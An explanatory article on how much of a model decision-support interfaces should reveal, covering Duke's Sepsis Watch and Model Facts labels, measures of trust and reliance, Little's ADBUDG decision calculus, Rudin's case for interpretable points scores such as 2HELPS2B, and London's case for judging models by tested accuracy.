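# How much of a model a decision-support interface should show its users

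## What a decision-support interface can show or hide

A decision-support system gives a person a forecast, a score or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use such systems to find patients who are getting worse, lenders to estimate who will repay a loan, and plant operators to predict how a process will change. Each system contains a model, which turns inputs into an output, and an interface, which shows the user some part of this. The interface's designer chooses which part to show, and that choice affects what users understand, how far they follow the output and which of its errors they catch.

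A model's internal workings are the inputs, weights, rules or steps it uses to produce its output. A black-box display shows the output without them. The model behind such a display can be as simple as a one-line formula, although many writers use "black box" only for models too complicated for anyone to follow.

### A hospital risk alert

Sepsis is an abnormal inflammatory response to infection that can lead to organ failure. It is the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States, and doctors have no single agreed way to diagnose it. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes Sepsis Watch, a system that a team at Duke University built to detect sepsis early. Every hour, a neural network computes a risk score for each adult patient from medical history, vital signs and laboratory results. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response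 team follows the scores on an iPad, which shows patients who score above 60% in red and patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis in black. The nurse, who may not diagnose or treat sepsis alone, phones the emergency physician in charge of each of these patients, and the physician decides whether to treat.

The physician, who makes the decision, never sees the app directly. A nurse gives the physician a risk category over the telephone, so the nurse is in effect part of the interface. The team had a nurse screen the alerts and make the calls to limit alarm fatigue, the tendency of staff to ignore alarms that come too often. An earlier alert at the same hospital had opened a pop-up more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications.

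### What the screen can leave out

A model's inputs are easy to show but also easy to forget. Users cannot guess them from the output, because models for the same condition can use different data. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a review, covers sepsis models that draw on laboratory results, medication records and nursing notes, as well as one that uses only six vital signs. A nurse who can see the inputs may notice that the model did not use this morning's blood test.

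The Duke team did not explain the network's internal workings. It judged that users cannot reliably follow how this kind of network relates inputs to outputs, and it noted that regulations promote the same treatment for sepsis whatever the cause.

A score can also mislead users by appearing certain. At the 60% alert threshold, the model's positive predictive value was 20%, meaning that one flagged patient in five was a true case. A nurse who read the score as a probability would expect more than three in five. The same review cites a sepsis model with a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 26%, so it raised false alarms for only 2 in 100 patients without sepsis but missed 74 in 100 patients who had it. Lowering the alert threshold of such a model catches more cases but interrupts staff more often, and a user who does not know the threshold cannot tell how far to trust the absence of an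 alert.

An interface can also show or hide rejected alternatives, the outputs that the model ranked below the one on the screen. For a diagnostic model, these are the other possible illnesses. For a yes-or-no alert, the nearest equivalent is a patient whose score of 58% is too low to turn their card red.

An interface can also show the conditions under which a model was tested. Duke's one-page "Model Facts" sheet, styled like a drug label, lists a model's inputs, test results and warnings, including a warning that the model was not trained or evaluated on patients in intensive care. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) write in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* that the purpose of such a sheet is to ensure clinicians know how and when to use an output, and how and when not to. A similar sheet, for a model that predicts death in hospital, forbids staff to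 use the score to decide who gets an intensive care bed. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* explains why with a well-known case in which a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma, because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care and treated them well. Withholding intensive care because of these low scores would have removed the treatment that produced them.

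Information about a model is of little use to clinicians who can't reach it while they work. Clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted it available whenever they used the system, preferably inside the software.

Finally, an interface can show the current state of the system. During its six-month pilot, Sepsis Watch was available 99.34% of the time. The web application went down briefly twice, and the data stopped updating once. Stale data is harder to notice than an outage, because an old score looks exactly like a new one unless the display shows a time or a warning. The developers kept a 55-inch monitor in their office to watch the live application and the model's output.

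The information an interface shows can also be sorted by the questions it answers for users. In *Bringing Transparency Design into Practice*, Eiband, Schneider and colleagues (2018) draw on a list of questions that people may ask about a system: what went in, what came out, how certain the result is, why the system produced it, why it did not produce something else, how the system works in general, what would happen if the user did something different, and what else the system can do. They separate the content of an explanation from its form, and they find no agreement among researchers on whether to give users everything or a selection. Showing everything adds to cognitive load, the mental effort that a display requires of its user, but hiding information can also cause problems. The fitness app that they worked on sometimes chose short workouts so that the body could recover, but did not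 tell users why. Some users put two or three days of workouts into one session and risked injury.

### Simple models, simple displays and simplified explanations

A hospital that asks for "something simpler" than a neural network might receive any of several products, which differ in what users can check.

A decision-support interface may use a model simple enough to show in full. The qSOFA score, a bedside tool for sepsis, gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state, and clinicians commonly read two points or more as high risk. A nurse can add up the score without a computer, and the whole model fits on the screen. The drawback is lower accuracy. *Machine-Learning-Based Laboratory Developed Test for the Diagnosis of Sepsis in High-Risk Patients* calls such scores simple and transparent but rates their sensitivity and specificity as suboptimal.

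An interface can put a simple display on a complex model, as Sepsis Watch does. A nurse can read its red card in a second but can't learn from it how the network combines a pulse and a blood test.

An interface might instead pair a complex model with a simplified explanation. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* presents an ensemble, which pools the outputs of several models, together with SHAP, a method that calculates how much each input contributed to a particular output. The screen could then show the two or three measurements that raised a patient's risk most. That list is short, but the model is still complex. If the explanation is itself a simple model that approximates the complex one, it is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is how closely it matches. A nurse can check the qSOFA model by checking its arithmetic, but checking a list of contributing factors does not check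 the model that produced the risk estimate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, make this distinction between models that are simple from the start and explanations added afterwards. They also argue that nobody can measure "interpretability" itself. A designer can change the number of inputs or reveal the weights, and a researcher can then measure what users do. Most disputes about display concern four such outcomes.

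### How researchers measure the effect on users

Comprehension is a user's grasp of what the model does. The easy way to measure it is to ask people whether they understand, but *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes these self-reports from understanding demonstrated in small tasks and quizzes. The most common task is simulation, in which the user predicts the model's output for a new case and the researcher compares the prediction with the real output. If the user expects a price of $1 million and the model gives $1.1 million, the simulation error is $100,000. A small error shows that the user can predict the model's output, but not that they know whether the output is right.

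*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) treats trust as an attitude and uses a definition by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, who describe it as the belief that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers cannot observe an attitude, so they measure trust with questionnaires, such as a standard 12-item scale, and average the answers. Trust is calibrated when it is high where the model is reliable and low where it is not. A physician with calibrated trust in Sepsis Watch would give its scores more weight in the emergency department than in intensive care, where the model was untested.

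Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the user's decision follows the model's output. For choices between fixed options, the simplest measure is how often the user's answer agrees with the model's. But agreement is weak evidence of reliance because the user can reach the same answer independently, so most studies have the user answer first, then show the output, then allow a change. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes a stricter method that counts only four outcomes. It leaves out cases in which the user's first answer and the model's are both right or both wrong, because these cannot show whether the user can tell good advice from bad.

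| User's first answer | Model's output | User's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the model |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

The table gives two fractions. Relative AI reliance is how often users switched to the model's answer when they began wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they began right and the model was wrong. A good display should raise both. If a study reports only one, users who always follow the model, or never do, can appear to be using good judgement. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance.

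For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

Suppose a user first estimates 100, sees the model's estimate of 200 and settles on 150. The user has moved 50 out of a possible 100, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that the person adopted it entirely (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*). People occasionally move past the advice, and researchers then commonly record the value as 1, as in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*.

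The formula gives no value when the user's first estimate already equals the model's. With absolute values it also ignores direction. A user who starts at 100, sees 200 and retreats to 50 gets 0.5, the same as one who moves to 150. Bailey and colleagues give the formula without the absolute signs, which would make the first case −0.5. The weight also doesn't measure accuracy, so whether a high weight is good depends on the model. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), which applies the measure to family doctors' estimates of cancer risk, notes that researchers typically read values under 0.5 as a sign that people discount advice too heavily. They do so because an even average works best when adviser and user come from the same population. A validated risk calculator does not come from the population of family doctors, so the right weight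 for a model may be well above or below 0.5.

Error detection is the user's ability to notice and correct a wrong output. Researchers test it by including cases where they know the model is badly wrong and measuring how far users depart from its output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues use the distance between the user's final estimate and the model's prediction, which also serves as a measure of reliance on ordinary cases. A large distance is desirable when the model is badly wrong but usually harmful otherwise. Someone who rejects every output will catch every error, so a detection rate means little without the rate at which the same person rejects correct outputs.

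### Why trust and reliance come apart

People often follow what they trust, but Scharowski and colleagues argue that trust only makes this probable, because workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also affect what people do. A physician may trust Sepsis Watch but overrule it after examining the patient. A nurse with no time to check may follow it despite her doubts. People can even follow an assistant they rate as unreliable, as reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

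Loose vocabulary makes the gap harder to see. Scharowski and colleagues compare two studies that both set out to measure trust. One counted how often people followed the machine's advice, and the other used a survey. Such results can appear to conflict when they concern different things, and a designer who reads that a display "increased trust" has to find out which measure went up.

### Five views of what belongs on the screen

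The five main views on what an interface should display would each give the nurse's iPad a different screen. Some researchers would replace the network with a model small enough to show whole, so that staff could work through every step. Others would keep the network, hide its workings and show the score with evidence of how well it performed in tests. Supporters of progressive disclosure would show a short answer first and more detail when the user asks for it or needs it. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* describes a version in which clinicians can ask about a heart-risk score's variables, its method and the patients behind it. An ecological interface would focus on the system under control instead of the model, showing the system's limits and relations (in a chemical plant, the balance of mass in and out) so that the operator can see what is possible. Still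 others would show reasons to doubt the result, such as low confidence or a poor record on similar cases, or would add cognitive forcing, a step that makes users think before they accept an output. The interface might, for instance, ask for their own answer first. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, study several displays of this last kind.

The views overlap, and a product can draw on more than one. Their proponents disagree about how to choose the critical parts of a model without misleading users, and about whether seeing more helps users understand the model, trust it sensibly and catch errors. Language models add another difficulty because they can produce a reasoning trace, which is text generated while working towards an answer that may not reflect how the model reached it. Proponents also disagree about responsibility, because the emergency physician who hears "high risk"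 over the telephone signs for the treatment and has to answer for it without having seen what the score was based on.

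## The case for a model small enough to show whole

If the emergency physician's risk score came from a model that fitted on a card, the nurse could read out the whole calculation over the telephone. Some researchers therefore want to simplify the model itself, so that the interface can show all of it. John Little, an operations researcher at MIT, set out this idea as early as 1970 in *Models and Managers*, an article about why managers almost never used the mathematical models that specialists built for them.

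### Little's six requirements

Managers answer for results, so they often prefer a rough analysis that they understand to a complex model whose assumptions they cannot find. In the working paper that preceded the article, Little (1969) wrote that the manager usually lacked the background to study the model, looked for something it had left out and cited the omission as a reason to postpone using it. The specialist then added the missing piece, which made the model even harder to understand. Meanwhile, the manager went on deciding with a mental model far simpler than the one he had rejected.

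Little proposed a different kind of model, a set of numerical procedures that process data and judgements to help a manager decide. He called it a decision calculus and set six requirements for it.

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Simple | The user can easily understand the model. |
| Robust | The user will find it hard to get absurd answers from it. |
| Easy to control | The user knows which inputs would produce a desired output. |
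| Adaptive | The user can adjust the model as new information arrives. |
| Complete | The model includes every important phenomenon, even if someone has to estimate its effect by judgement. |
| Easy to communicate with | The user can change inputs quickly and understand the new outputs. |

"Simple" and "complete" conflict, as Little acknowledged, because each phenomenon a builder adds gives the user more to understand. But leaving things out is dangerous, especially when a computer uses the model to search for the best plan. If the model omits the fact that advertising eventually stops working, the search may recommend spending without limit.

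Little's answer was to require completeness only on important issues. As he explained in *Comments on “Models and Managers”* (Little, 2004), this means the builder has to leave out the unimportant ones. The model can't determine which issues are important, so somebody must still decide. Little also let managers estimate effects that nobody had measured, so the builder did not have to omit them for lack of data. Feinberg, Hauser and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Legacy of John Little for Marketing Science* that this advice caused controversy, although Little wanted measured data to replace the estimates as soon as it was available.

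### Four answers that fix a curve

Little's example is an advertising model called ADBUDG, which predicts a brand's market share from its advertising budget. The computer asks the product manager for four numbers: the brand's share if advertising stops, its share if advertising rises to saturation, its share at the current budget, and its share if the budget goes up by half. It then draws a smooth curve through the answers. *Market Response Model*, an online reference on marketing formulas, gives the equation, which with slightly different letters is:

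share = min + (max − min) × a^g / (d + a^g)

Here a is advertising as a multiple of the level that holds share steady, so a = 1 is the current budget and a = 1.5 is 50% more. The minimum and maximum are the shares at zero advertising and at saturation. The constants d and g set the shape of the curve between those limits, and neither would mean anything to most product managers.

Suppose that a manager expects a share of 20% with no advertising, 60% at saturation, 40% at the current budget and 48% with half as much again. The first two answers are the minimum and the maximum. At a = 1, the term a^g equals 1 whatever g is, so the third answer fixes d:

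40 = 20 + 40 × 1 / (d + 1), so d = 1

The fourth answer then fixes g:

48 = 20 + 40 × 1.5^g / (1 + 1.5^g), so 1.5^g = 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33 and g = ln 2.33 / ln 1.5 ≈ 2.09

The model can now predict the share for any budget. Doubling the budget gives about 52%, and halving it gives about 28%. No budget can take the share below 20% or above 60%, so the form of the equation prevents some absurd answers. A straight line has no such limits, and Little pointed out that a search for the most profitable budget on one would end at zero or infinity.

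The answers also determine the curve's shape. Because g is greater than 1, the curve is S-shaped, so the first dollars have little effect, later ones have more, and the effect fades near saturation. If the manager had answered 44% instead of 48% to the last question, g would be exactly 1 and each extra dollar would have less effect than the one before. The manager does not need to know this. Little thought a computer should prompt users in their own language and calculate the constants itself.

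His paper includes a printout for Groovy, an example brand of molasses, so a reader can check the equation. The four answers are 1.77%, 2.25%, 1.86% and 1.95%, and the same arithmetic gives d = 4.333 and g = 2.357, the values at the bottom of the printout. The figures above them are more useful. They come from ADBUDG II, a version of the model that carries market share over from one quarter to the next. It estimates that an extra dollar of advertising in the first quarter would add $1.63 to the year's profit after covering its own cost. An extra dollar in the fourth quarter would lose 38 cents, because the year would end before most of the benefit arrived.

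Little hid only constants that the manager had set with his own answers and could change by answering differently. One product manager used ADBUDG II in a quarterly review after both sales and advertising had fallen below plan. When Little's team ran the model with the actual budget, the lower advertising explained only part of the lost sales. The manager had to decide whether advertising had a stronger effect than he had thought or something else was wrong. He chose the second explanation, so the team changed the input for effects other than advertising and forecast the rest of the year again.

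A model this easy to control is also easy to abuse, because a manager can adjust the inputs until the output supports a decision he has already made. Little admitted that this sounded bad, but he argued that most managers would seek objective accuracy where they could get it. Where they could not, he thought they should stay in control, since they would not use a model that might force them to do things they did not believe in.

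The evidence on models that rely on such estimates is mixed. Little listed two field experiments and one laboratory study in which these models improved decisions. Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin ran two further sets of laboratory experiments, in which people who used such a model made worse decisions on average. Showing the 48% figure lets a colleague question it, which a hidden estimate would not, but it does not reveal the true effect of advertising.

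### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Little wanted simple models because managers would not use complicated ones, whereas Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants them because courts and hospitals do use complicated ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that when a decision can harm someone's health or take away their freedom, designers should build an interpretable model instead of adding an explanation to a black box. An interpretable model's form is restricted so that people can follow it or so that it respects known facts about the subject. For data in tables, the usual restriction is sparsity, which means using few inputs or rules. Rudin's reason is that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

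The argument applies to high-stakes decisions, where even one wrong prediction may be unacceptable, but not to every use of machine learning. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) places handwriting recognition and online advertising among the low-stakes tasks for which the field originally developed its methods. An advertiser, for example, can tolerate many wrong predictions.

Rudin's central objection is that any surrogate used to explain a complex model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, people could use the surrogate instead and would not need the complex model. A surrogate that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

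Even a surrogate that always gives the same output as the original model may calculate it differently. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The journalists' model could have imitated the scores well without showing how COMPAS calculated them.

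Rudin also describes practical problems for decision-makers. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to do that themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. The score also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. A defendant could spend longer in jail because of a typing mistake that nobody in court could see.

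Her alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for anyone else. On the Broward data, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms.

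This comparison is damaging to COMPAS but is weaker evidence against complex models in general. As Rudin herself notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. Matching this secret model doesn't show that the three rules can match the best that machine learning can do.

Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time, but she considers the extra effort worthwhile to avoid a flawed decision. She thinks the profit in secret models is a harder obstacle, since few companies could charge for a model of three rules that anyone can copy. She therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the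 same task.

### How a computer learns a points score

Doctors have written hundreds of points scores by hand, and many look as simple as qSOFA. An algorithm called RiskSLIM produces scores of the same kind from data. It chooses a number of points for each possible item so as to make the following quantity as small as possible:

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of bⱼ that are not zero)

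with every bⱼ a whole number from −10 to 10

The data cover n patients. For patient i, xᵢⱼ records whether item j is present, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient had the condition and −1 if not. Item j is worth bⱼ points, so the inner sum is the patient's total, including a starting value that is the same for everyone.

The first part is the logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes. If a patient's total is 2, the model puts the risk at 88%. The loss is then 0.13 if the patient had the condition and 2.13 if not. Minimising the average loss favours totals that correspond to realistic probabilities. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes an older method, SLIM, which counted wrong classifications instead. That suits a yes-or-no answer, but the count is the same whether the predicted risk is 55% or 95%.

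The second part penalizes length by adding λ to the total for every item with points. If λ is 0.01, an item stays on the card only if it reduces the average loss by at least 0.01. Raising λ makes the card shorter and usually less accurate.

The whole-number rule lets a person add up the score without a calculator, but it makes good weights much harder to find. Rudin reports that ordinary statistical models tend to be inaccurate once their weights are rounded. Rounding turns a weight of 0.4 into 0 and one of 0.6 into 1, for example, although the two were nearly equal. Trying every combination of weights is impractical, because ten possible items with 21 possible values each give about 17 trillion combinations.

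*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes a faster search method, RiskSLIM. A graph of the loss is bowl-shaped, and RiskSLIM places flat planes against the underside of the bowl at points it has already tried. The planes are much easier to calculate with than the bowl, and because they never rise above it, they give a lower limit on the loss of any untested score. RiskSLIM can therefore discard whole groups of scores that cannot beat the best one found so far. When no groups are left, it has proved that its score is the best possible for that data, value of λ and range of points. According to Rudin, this takes a few minutes for a moderate number of items, regardless of the number of patients.

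A score called 2HELPS2B came out of this method. Some critically ill patients have seizures that only an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, can reveal. The score estimates their risk from six items. As MDCalc's *2HELPS2B Score* lists them, they include a previous seizure, scattered epileptic discharges and any repeating pattern faster than two cycles a second. Five of the items are worth one point each, and the sixth, brief bursts of rhythmic discharges, is worth two. A team led by Struck (2017) published the risk for each total:

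| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

These figures follow the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score)), which corresponds to a starting value of −3. As with Little's curve, nobody needs the formula at the bedside, because the table lists the risk for every possible score. A doctor who disagrees with a result can point to the item responsible.

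In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh and colleagues (2020) found that the score also remained valid in a separate group of patients. They then calculated how long staff should keep recording before the remaining risk falls below 5%. One hour is enough for a patient who scores 0, and a score of 1 requires 12 hours. For scores of 2 or more, they recommend at least 24 hours.

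But the card does not contain everything a user needs. QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score* warns that it does not apply to patients recovering from cardiac arrest or admitted for planned epilepsy monitoring, which a user could not learn by checking the arithmetic. Most of the items also require someone who can read an EEG, and the model can be small partly because that person has already reduced hours of recording to six answers.

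### How much accuracy a simple model loses

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her evidence comes mostly from tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. She and her colleagues gained more by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and starting again. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. An interpretable model won a prize and was no less accurate than a black box.

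Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect such results. Many different models may predict almost equally well on the same data, and she uses the term "Rashomon set" for those whose performance is within a chosen distance of the best. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin acknowledges that this is an argument about likelihood, so it does not guarantee that a simple model exists for any particular dataset or that anybody can find it.

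Recent comparisons support her on some tabular datasets. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. In the main comparison it scored 0.8430. CatBoost and XGBoost, two widely used methods that combine many decision trees, scored 0.8439 and 0.8430, and the best of the newer neural networks scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided before the test to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. The interpretable model took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the best network took more than 19 minutes. However, a set of curves is much longer than a points card, so this result supports readable models more than very small ones.

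Simple models do less well in other tables. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several methods on seven datasets, using a measure that weights each class equally and has a maximum of 1. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a single decision tree are the traditional interpretable choices.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
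| CH | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| CR | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| SB | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| CO | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| GE | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| CA | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |

On five of the datasets, the better of the two simple models comes within 0.05 of XGBoost. It falls short by about 0.10 on CO and by 0.19 on GE. The choice of simple model can matter more than the choice between simple and complex. On CA, for example, logistic regression fails badly, while the tree does nearly as well as XGBoost. A designer who tries only one interpretable method may wrongly conclude that the task needs a black box. Even a tree that is called interpretable may not fit on a screen if it has hundreds of branches.

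*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) offers some help with the choice by testing sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually rank highest, and features of the dataset help predict the ranking. The ranking is harder to predict for sorting cases into classes. Methods that search for the sparsest model take much longer to train, as Rudin's account of the mathematics suggests.

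The loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model can also be large on ordinary tabular data. In *Are you sure?* (2020), Burkart, Robert and Huber used 14 facts about Portuguese students to predict their final grades on a scale from 0 to 20. Their linear model was wrong by 4.64 points on average, and their random forest, which combines many decision trees, was wrong by 2.90. They compared only one interpretable model with the forest, so a more accurate interpretable model may exist, but a school with only these two would get much less accurate predictions from the one it could read.

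Burkart and colleagues then gave the predictions to 80 people, who had already made their own estimates and could revise them. Those who saw the linear model's workings did not move further towards its advice than those who received the forest's advice, with or without an explanation. They had been told the linear model's average error, so their caution may have been sensible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used apartment prices to test whether people catch more of a model's errors when they can see its workings.

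### Images and language

A short list of inputs makes little sense for a photograph, because a single pixel means nothing alone. Rudin accepts this and proposes a different kind of interpretability for images. Experts often identify a bird by comparing parts of it, such as the head or throat, with birds they know. She describes a neural network that does something similar. During training, it selects parts of pictures as typical examples of each species. It then measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble those examples and adds up the weighted similarities to reach an answer.

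Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they replace, although they are harder to train. The comparisons on the screen are part of the real calculation, which is an advantage over an explanation added afterwards. But a large network still determines what counts as similar. A user can see that it matched one throat with another but can't check whether the match was based on the feathers or the lighting. The model is easier to examine than an ordinary network, but it is still too large to show whole.

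Language is harder still to handle with a model this small, because a points score needs inputs that each mean something on their own, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Rudin's examples of interpretable models cover rules, points scores and images, but not text. A points score could count suspicious words in an email, but it could not write a patient's discharge summary.

When only a complex model can do the job, users need a reason to rely on it other than seeing how it works. After an exchange with Marshall Fisher in 2004, Little came to accept that managers could learn to trust such a model if they saw enough evidence that it worked. Fisher, who had built models for logistics and retail companies, reported that simple, transparent models always did better when a manager was closely involved, and that most of his own failures came from giving managers black boxes. But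 he had also seen complex models plan delivery routes overnight, unsupervised, once they had passed a period of testing.

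## The case for hiding the workings and showing a tested result

Doctors accept many drugs on the same kind of evidence that supports Fisher's delivery models, a record of successful tests. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for about fifty years although its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used these examples to argue that hospitals should judge a model by its tested accuracy, even if nobody can explain how it reaches its answers. On this view, a nurse needs to know how often the scores have been right, but not how the network produces them.

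### London's argument from medicine

London accepts that explanations deserve weight in some fields. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will hold because engineers know most of the causes involved and can calculate their effects. Doctors know far less about the causes of disease, and London describes treatments that had a convincing explanation and still failed. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than the control group.

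If explanations are this unreliable, a hospital that picks a less accurate model because staff can follow it gains little and exposes patients to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He adds that doctors' judgement is also opaque. A doctor whose patient differs from the people in a trial adjusts the treatment from experience, and colleagues often can't tell which facts led to the decision. A hospital can at least test a model on thousands of past cases and improve it.

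He also worries that people are more likely to misuse a model they can read. One model linked a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of returning to hospital. A reader can see that link without learning why it exists or what staff could do to keep the patient well.

People often cite the pneumonia model that gave asthmatics a low risk of death as a reason to favour readable models. London argues instead that the model was right about patients who receive standard care, and that the mistake would be using its scores to decide who gets intensive care. London would therefore limit each model to the exact task for which researchers have tested it.

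This answer relies heavily on the testing. The pneumonia model would have scored well against past records, because the asthmatics in those records did survive more often. A trial on new patients could expose the danger, and London wants trials that compare a model with standard care before hospitals adopt it. But someone who could read the model might notice its odd handling of asthma before it put any patient at risk.

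### Why an explanation cannot vouch for one prediction

Rudin concluded that hospitals should use readable models because added explanations are weak. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) see a similar weakness but recommend thorough testing instead. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, they argue that for decisions about a single patient, current explanation methods are unlikely to give clinicians the trust and transparency that supporters promise.

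Suppose a model reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray and the screen highlights part of the left lung. The highlight shows where the model detected something, but the doctor still has to guess whether it was fluid, the edge of the heart or a flaw in the image. A list of measurements has the same problem. A fast pulse and a high white cell count seem like good reasons to suspect sepsis, even when the patient is recovering from an operation and has no infection. The doctor may become more confident without learning whether the prediction is right.

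Highlights of this kind, known as saliency maps, are also crude. The Decoder's *Clinical AI widespread method performs poorly in benchmark* reports that researchers found them too unreliable to validate individual decisions. The maps are often only 14 by 14 cells, and the software stretches them over an image of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each cell covers some 20,000 pixels. The researchers suspect this low resolution is one cause of the poor results.

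A small experiment suggests that clinicians may not gain confidence from such details anyway. Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues, in *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists’ Trust*, gave 47 critical care physicians three cases and a simulated system that predicted bacterial blood infection. Displaying the features behind the prediction lowered physicians' reported trust, though only at the edge of statistical significance, and made no detectable difference to how often they agreed with the system. With about 16 physicians in each of three groups, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

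Ghassemi does want people to use explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. A hospital's technical staff would then examine the workings, and the nurse would see their test results. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. That leaves room for decision support without explanations, where a clinician still makes the decision.

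### The fields of a Model Facts label

Such an interface would hide the workings and show the score with its measured accuracy for similar patients, its intended use and the situations in which nobody should rely on it. Duke's Model Facts label, which Sendak and colleagues divide into seven sections, covers most of this.

| Section | What the clinician learns |
|---|---|
| Model name, locale and version | Which model this is, which site the label covers and which edition is in use |
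| Summary | What the model does, in brief |
| Mechanism of risk score calculation | What data go in and what the resulting score means |
| Validation and performance | How well the model did in tests, and on which patients |
| Uses and directions | Which task and which patients the model is for |
| Warnings | When not to use the model |
| Other information | Where to find publications and further details |

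The label states the locale because accuracy varies between hospitals. Sendak and colleagues compare the label to the local data on antibiotic resistance that doctors consult before choosing a drug. A hospital that adopts the model needs a new label with results from its own patients, and staff should be able to see what changed between versions. A committee like the one that approves drugs would approve both the model and its label.

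The mechanism section includes the inputs but leaves out the weights and the steps between input and output, so the label is only partly a black-box display.

Sendak and colleagues write that publications about models rarely discuss uses or warnings. In their sepsis example, they tell staff to use the model only in settings where it has been evaluated and to stop using it for a patient after a first episode of sepsis. They also warn against letting the score assign treatment automatically.

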